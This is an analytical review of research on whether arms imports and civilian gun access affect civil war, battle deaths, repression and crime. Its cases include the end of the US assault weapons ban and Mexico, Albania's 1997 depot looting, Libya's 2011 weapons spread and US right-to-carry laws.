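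A government may buy tanks because it expects a rebellion. To get around this, Pamp and colleagues looked at purchases of ships, satellites, air-defence systems and anti-submarine weapons, which are of little use against rebels. Governments buy these because of foreign rivals, prestige or corruption, but tend to buy tanks and aircraft as well to keep their forces balanced. Pamp and colleagues used only the part of each country's tank and aircraft imports that these purchases predicted, since that part should not reflect fear of rebellion. The method fails if whatever leads a government to buy ships also provokes rebellion, and corruption could do both. After accounting for tank and aircraft imports, they found no link between the other purchases and war, which is reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out.

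Higher arms imports raised the risk of civil war. Pamp and colleagues estimated the risk for a high-risk country, one that is poor, unstable, recently at war, neither a democracy nor a full dictatorship, and run by a government that excludes large groups from power. Going from no imports to the highest level in the data raised the predicted chance of an outbreak from 59 to 80 per cent. For a country like Denmark, it rose from 0.09 to 0.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that arms do not cause civil war by themselves but make it more likely where conditions already favour it.

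Part of this contrast comes from the method. The model gives arms the same weight in every country, then converts the total risk into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The same increase in arms therefore raises the probability of war by many percentage points in a country near 50 per cent and by very few in a country near zero. The figures indicate where extra weapons would start the most wars, but they don't establish that weapons work differently in dangerous countries.

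Balestra and Caruso (2026), in *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset*, also studied major weapons, in 46 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2022. They tested whether war was more likely to break out in a country in years when its deliveries were unusually large for that country. A country at peace had about a 3 per cent chance of war breaking out in a given year. They estimate that going from no deliveries to 10 million of SIPRI's units raises that chance by about 3.6 percentage points, more than doubling it. Small deliveries made little difference.

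The timing makes this result hard to interpret. Only deliveries in the same calendar year as the outbreak had a clear effect, and some of those may have arrived after the fighting began. Balestra and Caruso reply that governments usually order such weapons years before delivery. They also found no link between an outbreak and deliveries in the following two years, which suggests that the wars didn't simply lead to more imports afterwards. But a government that expected fighting could still have ordered early. Balestra and Caruso looked for an outside cause of imports, like the ship purchases in the study by Pamp and colleagues, but found none strong enough to use.

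Small arms imports, by contrast, had no effect on the risk of civil war or even lowered it in 146 countries from 1993 to 2014, according to *Arming for conflict, arming for peace?* (Mehltretter 2022). One of the paper's methods separates countries with no real risk of civil war from those with some, so that arms purchases by safe countries don't blur the result. Another compares each country with itself over time, without dropping countries that never had a war. The same analysis in Mehltretter's dissertation, *Governments' and rebel groups' armaments and their impact on civil conflict* (2025), confirms that major weapons raise the risk.

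He attributes the difference to how the weapons are used. Any build-up by the government can tempt rebels to fight early, before the balance shifts further against them. But police also carry small arms and can use them to keep order, which makes a peaceful settlement easier. Poorer records of small arms may also explain the difference. Pamp and colleagues note that these records begin only in the 1990s and are less consistent than those of major weapons. Random errors could have hidden a real effect in the models that showed none, but they don't explain why small arms lowered the risk in other models.

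Mehltretter and Killicoat measure different kinds of access, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Killicoat found that cheaper Kalashnikovs are associated with more civil war, using the prices that buyers without government backing pay. Mehltretter used official imports, which mostly reflect what a state allows in. Both results could be right if guns prevent rebellion when they go to a working police force and encourage it when anyone can buy them cheaply. That would be evidence against equal access, but nobody has tested the two measures together on the same wars.

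### Whether more small arms make wars deadlier

Benson and Ramsay (2018), in *Transmission of Civil War Conflict through Trade Networks*, studied wars that had already begun. They matched legal imports of small arms and light weapons to battle deaths in 114 civil wars between 1992 and 2013. Imports averaged about $8.7 million per war-year. Half of the war-years had fewer than about 180 battle deaths, but the worst had more than 30,000.

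Heavy fighting makes governments buy more guns, so Benson and Ramsay needed a cause of imports that lay outside the war, and they used the end of other wars. Sri Lanka's recorded small arms imports fell from 5.9 million dollars in 2008 to about 476,000 in 2009, when its civil war ended. When a country stops buying like this, sellers have more to offer their remaining customers, at lower prices. The effect should be largest for countries that are near the country now at peace or have a direct trade route to it. Benson and Ramsay used closeness on the map and in the trade network to predict imports, then tested whether the predicted imports led to more deaths.

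| Method | Extra battle deaths a year per 1% more imports | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 0.3 | No |
| Map distance | 2.7 | Yes |
| Map distance, adjusted for year | 2.8 | Yes |
| Trade network | 1.8 | Borderline |
| Trade network, adjusted for year | 0.4 | No |
| Both | 2.3 | Yes |
| Both, adjusted for year | 1.4 | No |
| Both, with income and type of government | 2.2 | Yes |

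Benson and Ramsay's main estimate of about two extra deaths uses both kinds of closeness. When they adjusted for the year, to remove anything that affected all wars at once, two of the three estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The end of a war could also release foreign fighters or aid money to other wars. When Benson and Ramsay allowed for such things one at a time, the estimate stayed between 2.1 and 3.0. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but its size is not well established.

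Even if the average is right, applying it to particular wars can produce odd results. Benson and Ramsay calculate that South Korea's sale of 23,052 dollars' worth of small arms to Serbia in 1992, about 8 per cent of Serbia's imports that year, led to 16 battle deaths. At Killicoat's average price, that sum would buy about 49 Kalashnikovs, so one person would have died for every three rifles, which is hard to believe. In the model, a given percentage rise in imports adds the same number of deaths in a small war as in a huge one.

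They also estimate how much violence moves from one war to another. In an average year, the ending of wars saves about 4,242 lives, but the guns that then become available elsewhere lead to about 386 deaths, or 9 per cent of the number saved.

### When rebels are as strong as the government

Benson and Ramsay did not know which side received the imported guns. Mehrl and Thurner (2020), in *Military Technology and Human Loss in Intrastate Conflict*, came closer to testing equality between the two sides. They counted governments' imports of both major weapons and small arms, and asked whether the effect of these imports on battle deaths in civil wars from 1989 to 2011 depended on how strong the rebels were.

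Mehrl and Thurner found that additional government arms imports had no effect on the number of deaths where rebels were weaker than the government, but multiplied deaths where rebels had reached parity or superiority. The result held when they used outside causes of imports for both types of weapon.

They explain this by how each kind of war is fought. Weak rebels hide, lay ambushes and avoid open battle. A government hunting five hundred men in the mountains already has enough firepower to destroy them. It mainly lacks information about where they are, which more machine guns don't provide. Rebels who match the army can hold towns and fight along a front, so the government knows where they are and can use more weapons to attack harder and seek decisive battles. These rebels are strong enough to fight back, so many people die on both sides.

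This is the most direct statistical test of symmetry, and its result is evidence against the idea that balance limits bloodshed. But it covers only wars that had already started, so it leaves out any governments and opposition groups that stayed at peace because they were equally strong. Rebels who reach parity may also differ from other rebels in ways that make a war bloodier, such as having more popular support or facing a collapsing army. Finding an outside cause for the government's imports doesn't solve that problem, because the rebels' strength has other causes.

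Equal access to rifles is also evidently not enough to give rebels parity with a government. Mehltretter and his assistants collected evidence on the weapons of 270 rebel groups that fought between 1991 and 2018. Most had plenty of small arms and explosives but few major weapons, though many had substantial light weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles. Rebels are nevertheless almost always the weaker side, even with rifles much like the army's, because a government usually also has tanks, aircraft, money and more soldiers.

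Pamp, Thurner, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *Rebel-government militarization and the escalation of violence in civil wars*, used these data to test whether better-armed rebels fight bloodier wars. They found that only those without outside support do. They also found, as the earlier study did, that the effect of arming a government depends on the rebels' relative strength. This supports the parity result, though the two studies are not fully independent because Thurner worked on both.

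Unequal military strength may also shorten wars. Mehltretter treats a civil war as a contest in which each side keeps taking losses in the hope that the other will give up first. The larger the gap in strength, the sooner the weaker side should quit. He found that governments' imports of major weapons shortened wars against weaker rebels far from the capital, and that arms imports could reduce total deaths before a war ended. This fits Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that a clear imbalance can be safer than equality, although their model concerns whether war starts.

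### Why wars can be deadlier without being more frequent

Mehltretter found that small arms imports do not start more wars, and Benson and Ramsay found that these imports make wars deadlier. The two studies cover almost the same years, and their results are compatible because the likelihood of a war and its death toll have different causes. Pamp and colleagues argue that people go to war over issues such as who holds power, not over weapons. But once people are fighting, the supply of weapons limits how much harm they can do.

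Suppose three wars break out each year and each kills 180 people in its first year, for a total of 540. If small arms imports to all three countries doubled, Benson and Ramsay's headline estimate would imply about 157 more deaths in each, raising the total to about 1,010. Even if the new guns deterred one of the three wars, the other two would kill about 675 people. Deterrence would have to prevent nearly half of all wars to keep the toll at 540.

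The number of people a war kills also depends on how long it lasts. Four years of war at 400 deaths a year kill 1,600 people, while ten years at 200 deaths a year kill 2,000. Weapons that make each year deadlier can therefore save lives if they end the war much sooner. Mehltretter's evidence for this concerns major weapons held by governments, so it doesn't show that rifles held by everyone would have the same effect.

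The definition of war somewhat blurs the distinction between causing wars and making fighting deadlier. If a clash counts as a civil war only after 25 deaths, guns that make clashes deadlier should push some past that number and appear to cause new wars. That makes it more surprising that Mehltretter found no such effect for small arms. Deterrence may have offset it, or the records may be too poor to show it.

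### Small arms and state violence

Counts of battle deaths leave out much of the violence governments commit against unarmed people. De Soysa, Jackson and Ormhaug (2010), in *Tools of the torturer?*, tested whether small arms imports are associated with state violence such as torture and political killing. Using trade data for 1992 to 2004, they found that countries that imported more small arms showed less respect for the basic rights that protect people from such violence. They describe the effect as quite small, and the risk was much higher in autocracies than in democracies.

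In *Still Tools of Repression?*, Pfaff and Brender (2018) revisited the question with better data on repression in 176 countries from 1991 to 2010. They also found that small arms imports worsened respect for these rights, and that in autocracies the imports were associated with more repression. Using newer data and methods, Mehltretter could only partly confirm the link. The effect is probably real in some autocracies, but it is too small and unstable to show that small arms imports generally make governments more repressive.

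De Soysa and colleagues argue that the total harm could still be large, because civil wars use many small arms and lead to severe abuses. The argument holds if guns make wars more likely or worse. Mehltretter's results give little support for the idea that guns make wars more likely, so the argument depends mainly on whether they make wars worse.

The findings on repression also complicate the hopeful reading of Mehltretter's study. A police force with more rifles may prevent rebellion by keeping order fairly or by frightening people into silence, and either would appear as a lower risk of civil war.

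### Civilian guns and political freedom

Supporters of civilian gun ownership often argue that armed citizens keep governments honest. In *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?*, Kopel, Moody and Nemerov (2008) used Small Arms Survey estimates of civilian guns per person to divide 59 countries into four groups, then compared the groups' average ratings for freedom and corruption.

| Group of countries | Guns per 1,000 people | Political freedom (1 is best, 7 worst) | Corruption (10 is cleanest) | Economic freedom (100 is best) |
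|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most guns | 388 | 1.93 | 7.09 | 69.79 |
| Second | 145 | 2.80 | 4.35 | 63.59 |
| Third | 81 | 2.53 | 4.75 | 62.57 |
| Fewest guns | 24 | 2.32 | 4.31 | 63.03 |

The countries with the most guns did best on all three ratings, by a large margin on corruption. If guns protected freedom, political freedom should rise with gun ownership across the table, but among the other three groups it falls as guns become more common. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, are free and have few guns. The whole pattern depends on the top group, which includes Switzerland, Finland and the United States, but also Angola, Saudi Arabia and Yemen.

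Wealth could explain much of the result. Kopel and colleagues report that 18 of the 20 richest countries in the World Bank's ranking were politically free. People in rich countries can afford guns for hunting and sport, and rich countries also tend to have less corrupt governments. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that trusts its citizens may be more willing to let them own guns. Averages taken at one point in time cannot separate these explanations.

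The gun data are also weak for this purpose. They are rough, and they don't show how widely guns are spread. Kopel and colleagues would have preferred data on the share of households with a gun. In their example, ten homes can hold 22 guns in total whether three families own them or nine do, and only the second case resembles an armed citizenry. Following the same countries over time would better test whether guns protect freedom, but the Small Arms Survey's estimates are unreliable for measuring trends.

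Pooling very different countries can also hide opposite patterns. The Journalist's Resource describes a cross-national study in which more guns were associated with more homicides in Latin America but with comparatively fewer in Eastern Europe and Western countries.

### What import records leave out

The customs data that Benson and Ramsay use cover only legal trade that importers or exporters reported. The two researchers cite estimates that put unrecorded trade at up to 1.5 billion dollars a year, compared with about 8.5 billion of known trade. A few cheap illegal rifles can matter more to a rebel group than a large legal shipment does to an army, so even a small amount of unrecorded trade can be important. Customs records also do not show who ends up with the guns. If soldiers sell their rifles or lose them in battle, a government's imports can arm both sides, and researchers who count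 those imports as strengthening the government will misread what happened.

According to Mehltretter, rebels mostly capture their weapons from government stocks or get them from foreign backers. He and his assistants searched news reports, websites and document collections for evidence on 345 groups and found nothing for 75 of them. *Conflict Specific Capital* links the way rebels acquire weapons to the form their war takes, and explains the differences by how available weapons are and who controls the supply. If that is right, the missing information concerns a factor that shapes the war, and better records of government purchases would not replace it.

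Small yearly imports also don't mean that guns are scarce, because import figures leave out the weapons a country already has. A country with full armouries can fight a long war without importing more, and weapons from those armouries can spread across a region without passing through customs, as Libya's did in 2011.

Counting weapons also leaves out ammunition, which is used up in fighting, while a rifle can last for decades. An army that imports no rifles for a year can still fight harder if it receives more cartridges, and rebels with plenty of rifles may have to stop fighting when they run out of ammunition.

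## Sudden changes in gun supply as natural experiments

Fear of violence leads people to buy guns, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which the gun supply changes for reasons unrelated to local fear. For example, a neighbouring country may change its laws, or crowds may loot a foreign army's depots. If killings rise in places the new guns can easily reach, but not in similar places elsewhere, the guns are the likely cause. Domestic gun laws, such as those on carrying concealed guns in the United States, are harder to study because legislators often pass them in response to local crime.

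Gallea (2023), in *Weapons and war*, applied this idea to arms imports by African countries. Africa's arms suppliers sometimes become involved in conflicts themselves, which changes how much they export for reasons unrelated to their customers' politics. Gallea found that imports driven by these changes made internal conflict more likely, particularly attacks on civilians, and increased deaths among both fighters and civilians. Research on Mexico shows who got the guns in more detail than national import figures do.

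### The end of the US assault weapons ban

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of 19 named semi-automatic guns, including the AK series and the Colt AR-15, along with others that had certain military features. It also banned magazines holding more than ten rounds. Congress had set the law to expire after ten years, so its end in September 2004 was not a response to events in Mexico. California had its own ban from 1989 and kept it, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. Assault weapons therefore became easier to buy along most of the Mexican border, but not along California's part of it.

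Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, compared homicides in Mexican municipalities near the two stretches of border from 2002 to 2006. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in homicides near California from the change near the other three states. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole border equally, such as a rise in American demand for drugs. The comparison works only if smugglers could not easily move guns from Texas to the towns south of California. Dube and colleagues argue that they couldn't, because smugglers drove guns through official crossings one to three at a time and rival cartels controlled different crossings.

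They estimated the effect in several ways:

| Comparison | Extra homicides a year | Extra gun homicides a year |
|---|---|---|
| Border municipalities, simple totals | 160 | 123 |
| Border municipalities, statistical model | 181 | 132 |
| The same, adjusted for drugs, income and migration | 270 | 224 |
| All municipalities within 100 miles, by distance, fully adjusted | 238 | 235 |

They prefer the last estimate, which implies that homicides rose 60 per cent more at the crossings into Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in municipalities 100 miles away. Almost all the extra deaths were shootings, and they made up 21 per cent of all homicides in the area in 2005 and 2006. The margin of error runs from about 12 to about 130 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

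Several findings suggest that rifles were the cause. Homicides jumped within a quarter of the ban's end and hadn't changed unusually in the year before. The Mexican army seized more rifles near the three states, especially in seizures of several guns at once, but no more handguns. Neither non-gun homicides nor gun suicides diverged between the two stretches of border. Rifle production more than doubled in the three states after 2004 but stayed flat in California.

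### Where the new rifles did most harm

The effect was strongest in municipalities where local elections had become competitive. Dube and colleagues measured competition by the "effective number of parties", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Two parties with half the vote each give a score of 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Their model predicts 118 extra homicides a year if the whole area had average competition, and 444 if competition were one standard deviation higher. The difference was even larger where there was a lot of drug trafficking.

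Their explanation is that one party, the PRI, had dominated Mexican politics for about seventy years, and its mayors took bribes to leave particular cartels alone. These deals lasted because both sides expected the PRI to stay in power. When other parties began to win elections, the deals broke down, rival cartels moved in, and rifles became more useful. This fits Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, in which the same weapons are more dangerous when peace is worth less to the people who hold them.

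The start of the ban in 1994 did not reduce homicides in Mexico, which is the most awkward finding for the study. Dube and colleagues reply that the old deals were still keeping order then, and that a ban on new sales at first does little about the guns people already own. Both points are reasonable, but the two periods also differed in other ways. By 2004, trade with the United States had grown, and Mexican cartels had replaced Colombian ones as the main drug distributors.

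A second weakness is that only three of the 38 border municipalities lie next to California, so unrelated events in those three could distort the simple comparison. A cartel war near Texas could also look like an effect of the guns. Dube and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the municipalities closest to each of the three other states in turn, and the result held. Inkstick's *Troubled Geography Part II* notes that the ban's end was one of a series of US policy changes that increased the production and flow of guns. The estimate may therefore include some of the effect of the other changes, if California's stricter laws blunted them.

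Chicoine (2017), in *Homicides in Mexico and the expiration of the U.S. federal assault weapons ban*, studied the same event using close mayoral elections instead of the contrast with California. Towns where a party narrowly won should resemble towns where it narrowly lost, so he measured the gap in homicides between them and tested whether it changed when the ban ended. Gun homicides rose, more so near the border, while other homicides and other violent crime did not. Two studies using quite different methods therefore both find that the end of the ban led to more gun homicides in Mexico.

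Criminals got the rifles first, and Mexican law essentially barred citizens from owning high-calibre guns. The country had one legal gun shop, run by the defence ministry. The study therefore shows what happened when attackers became better armed and most victims did not. It also offers some evidence about rival cartels, since several could buy the rifles and killings rose despite any deterrence this created. But the cartels' access was unequal, because it depended on which crossings they controlled. *Should Mexico Adopt Permissive Gun Policies* describes later proposals to let citizens carry guns in cars and businesses for self-defence.

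Most research on trafficking lacks a comparison like this and relies on tracing. Dube and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the guns Mexico submitted for tracing by 2006 came from the United States, but Mexico had submitted only about a quarter of the guns it seized. They also cite traces linking most crime guns seized in Jamaica to Florida. A trace shows where a gun came from, but not how many killings would have happened without that gun. That also applies to the guns trafficked to gangs in Haiti.

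### Albania in 1997

In March 1997, after pyramid schemes collapsed and wiped out many Albanians' savings, crowds and criminal gangs looted army depots across the country. Estimates of the weapons they took range from 524,226, in Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues' *Ready or Not?* (2009), to 643,220, an early United Nations figure. The police figure is 549,775. GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, also lists 839 million items of ammunition. Its table of accidental explosions at munitions sites adds up to at least 139 deaths in Albania that year.

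Of these cases, Albania came closest to sudden symmetric access, because households could take rifles from the same depots as the gangs, in the same weeks. Recorded homicides rose from 248 in 1996 to 1,542 in 1997, so arming nearly everyone at once did not keep people safe in the short run. But the depots were open because the state had lost control, and killings would probably have risen that year even without the extra guns. Both changes affected the whole country at the same time, so there is no comparison group like the towns near California to help separate their effects.

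The Small Arms Survey found that violent deaths with and without guns rose and fell together in Albania, which suggests they had common causes. In Croatia, by contrast, gun homicides fell by 70 per cent between 2006 and 2013, independently of other homicides.

### From Albania's depots to Kosovo

The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force, was fighting Serbian rule just across the border in Kosovo, then a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority. In Khakee and Florquin's *Kosovo and the Gun* (2003), most of the 15 former KLA members interviewed thought the group had acquired few weapons before 1997. Nine said Albania was the most important channel afterwards. One described groups of up to 300 people walking into northern Albania and loading rifles onto their backs and onto horses and donkeys. In 2003 most types of weapon still cost 50 to 100 euros less near Kosovo's western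 border than in the centre and east, which also suggests that Albania was a source.

Nobody knows how many of the looted guns reached ethnic Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia. A common figure is about 150,000, but Khakee and Florquin call this "just an educated guess". They estimate that the KLA had 32,000 to 40,000 weapons in 1999, by multiplying about 20,000 fighters by 1.6 to 2 guns each, though the KLA's commander said that perhaps half of his soldiers had no weapon of their own. If both figures are right, most of the 150,000 guns went to civilians or to Macedonia. IWPR's *Armed to the Teeth* reports that the spread of arms in Macedonia accelerated suddenly after the looting.

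Khakee and Florquin think it is "almost certainly no coincidence" that the KLA's campaign grew rapidly after March 1997. The interviews make this plausible, but they don't measure how much of the violence the guns caused. Kosovo's Albanians had suffered years of repression, and many already had guns. Yugoslav police claimed in 1989 that people in Kosovo held 400,000 illegal weapons, though this may have been propaganda. The looting mainly added a large supply of military rifles.

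Here the new guns went to the weaker side, since the Serbian police and the Yugoslav army were already well armed and also supplied Serb militias. The guns didn't deter the Serbian forces, and the fighting escalated until NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and Serbian forces withdrew. A supporter of equal access could still say that the looting finally gave a persecuted population the means to resist. Whether Kosovo's Albanians were better off for having the rifles depends on how the repression would have continued without a war and whether NATO would have intervened anyway.

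### Libya in 2011

Few Libyan civilians owned guns before the country's civil war began in February 2011. Muammar Gaddafi's government had between 400,000 and one million firearms at the time, mostly Kalashnikovs, according to an estimate cited in *Brothers Came Back with Weapons* (Marsh 2017). A widely repeated figure of 20 million has no known method behind it. Gaddafi had spread arms depots around the country, probably so that civilians could fight an invader, and opposition forces took over many of them during the war.

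Mali is the clearest case of these weapons affecting another country. Hundreds of fighters from the Tuareg, a people of the central Sahara, drove home from Libya with anti-tank weapons, mortars and heavy machine guns, which had been scarce in northern Mali. They joined local separatists and began a rebellion in January 2012. Within three months, the government had lost large parts of the north. This sequence strongly suggests that the weapons mattered, but the fighters who brought them were experienced, so we can't separate the effect of the weapons from that of the fighters' return.

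After their first victories, the rebels relied less on weapons from Libya. French troops later seized tons of their equipment, most of which came from the Malian army. Its soldiers had abandoned their depots as they fled, and the weapons in each one helped the rebels take the next. The rebels also had the new weapons before anyone they threatened could respond. Officials in Niger complained that civilians were getting Libyan guns too, but a household rifle is little defense against a truck-mounted heavy machine gun.

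Marsh separates weapons that investigators traced to Libya from weapons that people suspect came from there:

| Country | Traced to Libya | Suspected or reported | What else to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | Rifles and two anti-aircraft missiles | Rockets and ammunition of types found in Libya | Rebels captured Malian army depots |
| Tunisia | Eight complete anti-aircraft missiles in one cache | Most weapons used in terrorist attacks, according to the authorities | Demand for illegal guns was low |
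| Syria | An anti-tank missile system and crates of shells | Further shipments by sea and air | Rebels also had captured stocks and foreign donors |
| Central African Republic | None confirmed as smuggled after the war began | Two Polish-made rifles, grenades and mortar bombs | Gaddafi may have sent some of these before 2011 |
| Nigeria | None confirmed | Press reports of deliveries to the jihadist group Boko Haram | Boko Haram captured large police and army stocks |

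Marsh concludes that the flow fell after 2013 and never reached the worldwide scale that many people, including him, had feared. Foreign troops disrupted the smuggling routes, and renewed fighting in Libya led Libyans to keep their weapons or buy more. By 2016 a Kalashnikov cost about 1,300 dollars there, which suggests there was no surplus. Marsh warned that if violence in Libya declined, weapons could start leaving the country again. ADF's *Libyan Cease-Fire Could Renew Arms Trafficking Across Borders* (2022) reports that Libya had again become a source of weapons for conflicts across the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara.

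### Measuring Libya's effect on the Sahel

Researchers disagree about whether the data show that the spread of weapons caused the rise of armed groups. Strazzari (2014), in *Libyan Arms and Regional Instability*, observed that weapons and new armed groups had spread together, but concluded that the evidence could not establish a strict causal link. Chávez and Swed (2024), in *Conflict contagion via weapons proliferation out of collapsed states*, combined United Nations records of arms smuggling with mapped data on violence and found that the sudden supply of arms had been "critical" to the rise of violent groups in the region.

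Libya's collapse came from outside these countries, but demand partly determined where the guns went afterwards. Tunisia, next door, received relatively few, while Gaza, much further away, received many because buyers there paid high prices. If smugglers deliver to places where people are preparing to fight, smuggling and violence will occur in the same places even where the guns had little effect on the fighting. Chávez and Swed's conclusion is convincing for northern Mali in 2012, where other evidence supports it, but less convincing for the region as a whole.

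*Protracted violence and insecurity* (Diori, Langnel and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 countries in and around the Sahel from 2012 to 2024 and found that "spillover" from Libya significantly increased armed conflict. The study adds little to the evidence about guns. Its measure of spillover combines conflict deaths, the number of violent incidents and each country's distance from Libya, but includes no data on weapons. As written, the formula includes a country's own conflict deaths, which are also the outcome it is meant to explain, so some relationship is almost guaranteed. The data also begin after Gaddafi's fall, so the study can't compare the region before and after the shock.

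### The years just after a shock

Natural experiments show what happens while a new supply of guns is still spreading, which is often when access is most uneven. In the laboratory game with rockets, most strikes came as soon as one player got ahead. Killings after a real supply shock might also fade once everyone has caught up, or they might continue because rivals now have better weapons and more deaths to avenge. The Mexican study covers only about two years after the ban ended, which is too short to tell. Extending it would not help much, since the government began a military campaign against the cartels in December 2006, and homicide rates near the border rose nearly fourfold in 2008 for reasons that would obscure any effect of the ban.

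Recorded homicides in Albania fell to 573 in 1998, 275 in 2000 and 208 in 2001, fewer than before the looting, even though most of the stolen guns were still missing. By September 2001, collection programmes had recovered 46 per cent of the looted machine guns, less than 8 per cent of the Kalashnikovs and 170 of the 38,000 pistols. This is good evidence that a heavily armed population need not stay as violent as it was just after the guns spread. The simpler explanation for the fall is that the government regained control, though armed households may have begun to deter each other. Some of the guns had also left the country, so part of their effect fell on Kosovo and Macedonia instead.

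Guns also arrive much faster than they disappear. Dube and colleagues doubted that a new US ban would quickly reduce killings in Mexico, because the existing stockpile there would shrink only as guns wore out or the authorities seized them. In Albania, police were still proposing another amnesty for weapons from 1997 during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to a news report cited in Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past*.

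## Studies of armed citizens, crime and self-defence

In Mexico the new rifles went to the cartels, while most of the people the cartels threatened stayed unarmed. In the United States, criminals already had guns, and concealed-carry laws made it easier for ordinary citizens to carry handguns too. These laws are therefore a more direct test of whether armed victims deter attackers. But legislators often passed them in response to crime, which makes their effect hard to isolate, and researchers have argued about the results for almost thirty years.

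### Why hidden guns might protect everyone

In 1990 the economist David Friedman argued that armed citizens deter crime, using an example that *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017) quotes and disputes. In the example, one old lady in ten carries a gun, and one in ten of those who carry would kill a mugger who attacked her. On average, one mugger dies for every hundred muggings. If a purse holds 50 dollars, a mugger risks a one per cent chance of death each time for that amount, and he may well give up mugging. On this argument, muggings can become rare even if few muggers are killed.

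The unarmed women benefit too, because a mugger can't tell who has a gun. Something similar has happened with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Ayres and Levitt which found that car theft fell where LoJack was introduced. Thieves can't see which cars have a transmitter, so they have a reason to leave all of them alone.

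But a mugger can hit the old lady before he asks for her purse, or bring a gun himself. In one survey of people imprisoned for gun offences, two-thirds said the chance of meeting an armed victim had influenced their choice to use a gun. Either response makes mugging less risky for the mugger than Friedman assumed and more dangerous for all his victims. LoJack doesn't have this drawback, since a thief can't use a stolen transmitter to steal another car.

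### Lott and Mustard's claim

Moody and Marvell define a "shall-issue" or right-to-carry law as one that requires the authorities to give a concealed-carry permit to any applicant without a criminal record or a history of mental illness. Under the older "may-issue" laws, officials could refuse, and they typically wanted applicants to show a particular need beyond self-defence.

Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, compared American counties from 1977 to 1992 and concluded that right-to-carry laws deter violent crime. They estimated that if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992, there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders, 4,000 fewer rapes, 11,000 fewer robberies and 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. They also found that criminals switched to property crimes where they could avoid meeting the victim, as deterrence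 would predict.

*Do Right-to-Carry Laws Deter Violent Crime?* (Black and Nagin, 1998) reanalysed Lott and Mustard's data and, like several other early papers, found no statistically significant effect. In 2004 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the dispute. It found that the estimates changed too much with the choice of control variables to support any conclusion. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented in part and said there was evidence that murders fell, but the other 15 members rejected his reading.

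Donohue and colleagues later worked out why the original model was so fragile. It adjusted for 36 groups defined by age, sex and race, which overlap so much that the model could not separate their effects. It implied, for example, that having more men in their thirties who were neither black nor white would drastically increase violent crime, and that having more women of the same description would reduce it just as drastically. The model also left out the number of police officers and prisoners, both of which affect crime.

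With data up to 2014, Lott and Mustard's own model no longer shows a statistically significant fall in crime after right-to-carry laws. One version of it implies that murder rates were 6 to 7 per cent higher ten years after a law took effect. When Donohue and colleagues replaced the model's 36 demographic groups with six, it implied that violent crime was about 10 per cent higher with the laws.

### A synthetic Texas

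A simple before-and-after comparison is also unfavourable to the laws. From 1977 to 2014, violent crime fell by 42 per cent in the nine states that never adopted such a law and by only 4 per cent in the 36 that adopted one in that period. But the states differ in many other ways, and no single state is a good match for Texas, for example, which adopted its law in 1996.

Synthetic control deals with this by combining several states into one. A computer calculates the mix whose crime rates best match those of Texas in the years before the law. The best match was 58 per cent California, 33 per cent Wisconsin and 10 per cent Nebraska (the figures are rounded). Crime in this "synthetic Texas" closely matched crime in the real one from 1977 to 1995, so its later path is an estimate of what would have happened in Texas without the law. Violent crime fell in both after 1996, but it fell further in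 the synthetic Texas. After ten years, the real Texas had 16.9 per cent more violent crime than the synthetic one.

Donohue and colleagues did the same for 33 states that adopted laws between 1981 and 2007. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was on average 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the synthetic states. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the analysis on states without a new law, as if those states had adopted one. The real gap for violent crime was too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The estimates for murder and property crime were also above zero, but not clearly so. They calculated that a typical state would have to double its prison population to offset the rise in violent crime.

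Changes in crime in the comparison states can distort the results. More than half of the synthetic Texas is California, for example, so if crime in California fell after 1996 for reasons unrelated to the Texas law, the law would look harmful. Averaging over 33 states removes such errors only if they are independent, but the comparisons repeatedly use the same few states without a law. There is probably also an error in the other direction, because guns stolen in right-to-carry states often end up in states with stricter laws. This raises crime in the comparison group and makes the laws look less harmful than they are.

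Critics using the same technique have also reached different results. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, describes a re-analysis of the 33 states that found more falls in violent crime than rises, and another national analysis that found a rise in homicide in only one of eight states, New Mexico. An essay from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that social science has not resolved the question after 25 years. That seems fair about the size of the effect but too pessimistic about its direction, since most recent studies find an increase.

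The evidence against large deterrent effects is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of harm. Deterrence should be clearest for robbery, because most robberies happen outside the home, where a permit matters. But Donohue and colleagues found no sign that robberies fell. They estimated increases of 7 to 9 per cent, though these estimates were uncertain. The share of robberies committed with a gun rose by 18 per cent in one analysis and 35 per cent in another. These results fit what the prisoners said about armed victims.

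### Stolen guns and slower police

Permit holders rarely lose their permits for misconduct. Defenders of the laws cite this, but it is weak evidence, because only a small fraction of one per cent of Americans commit a gun crime in any year, and people with felony convictions can't get a permit. Some permit holders have killed people in quarrels. In 2013 two Michigan permit holders pulled over to settle a dispute about tailgating and shot each other dead. The laws could raise crime even if every permit holder behaved well.

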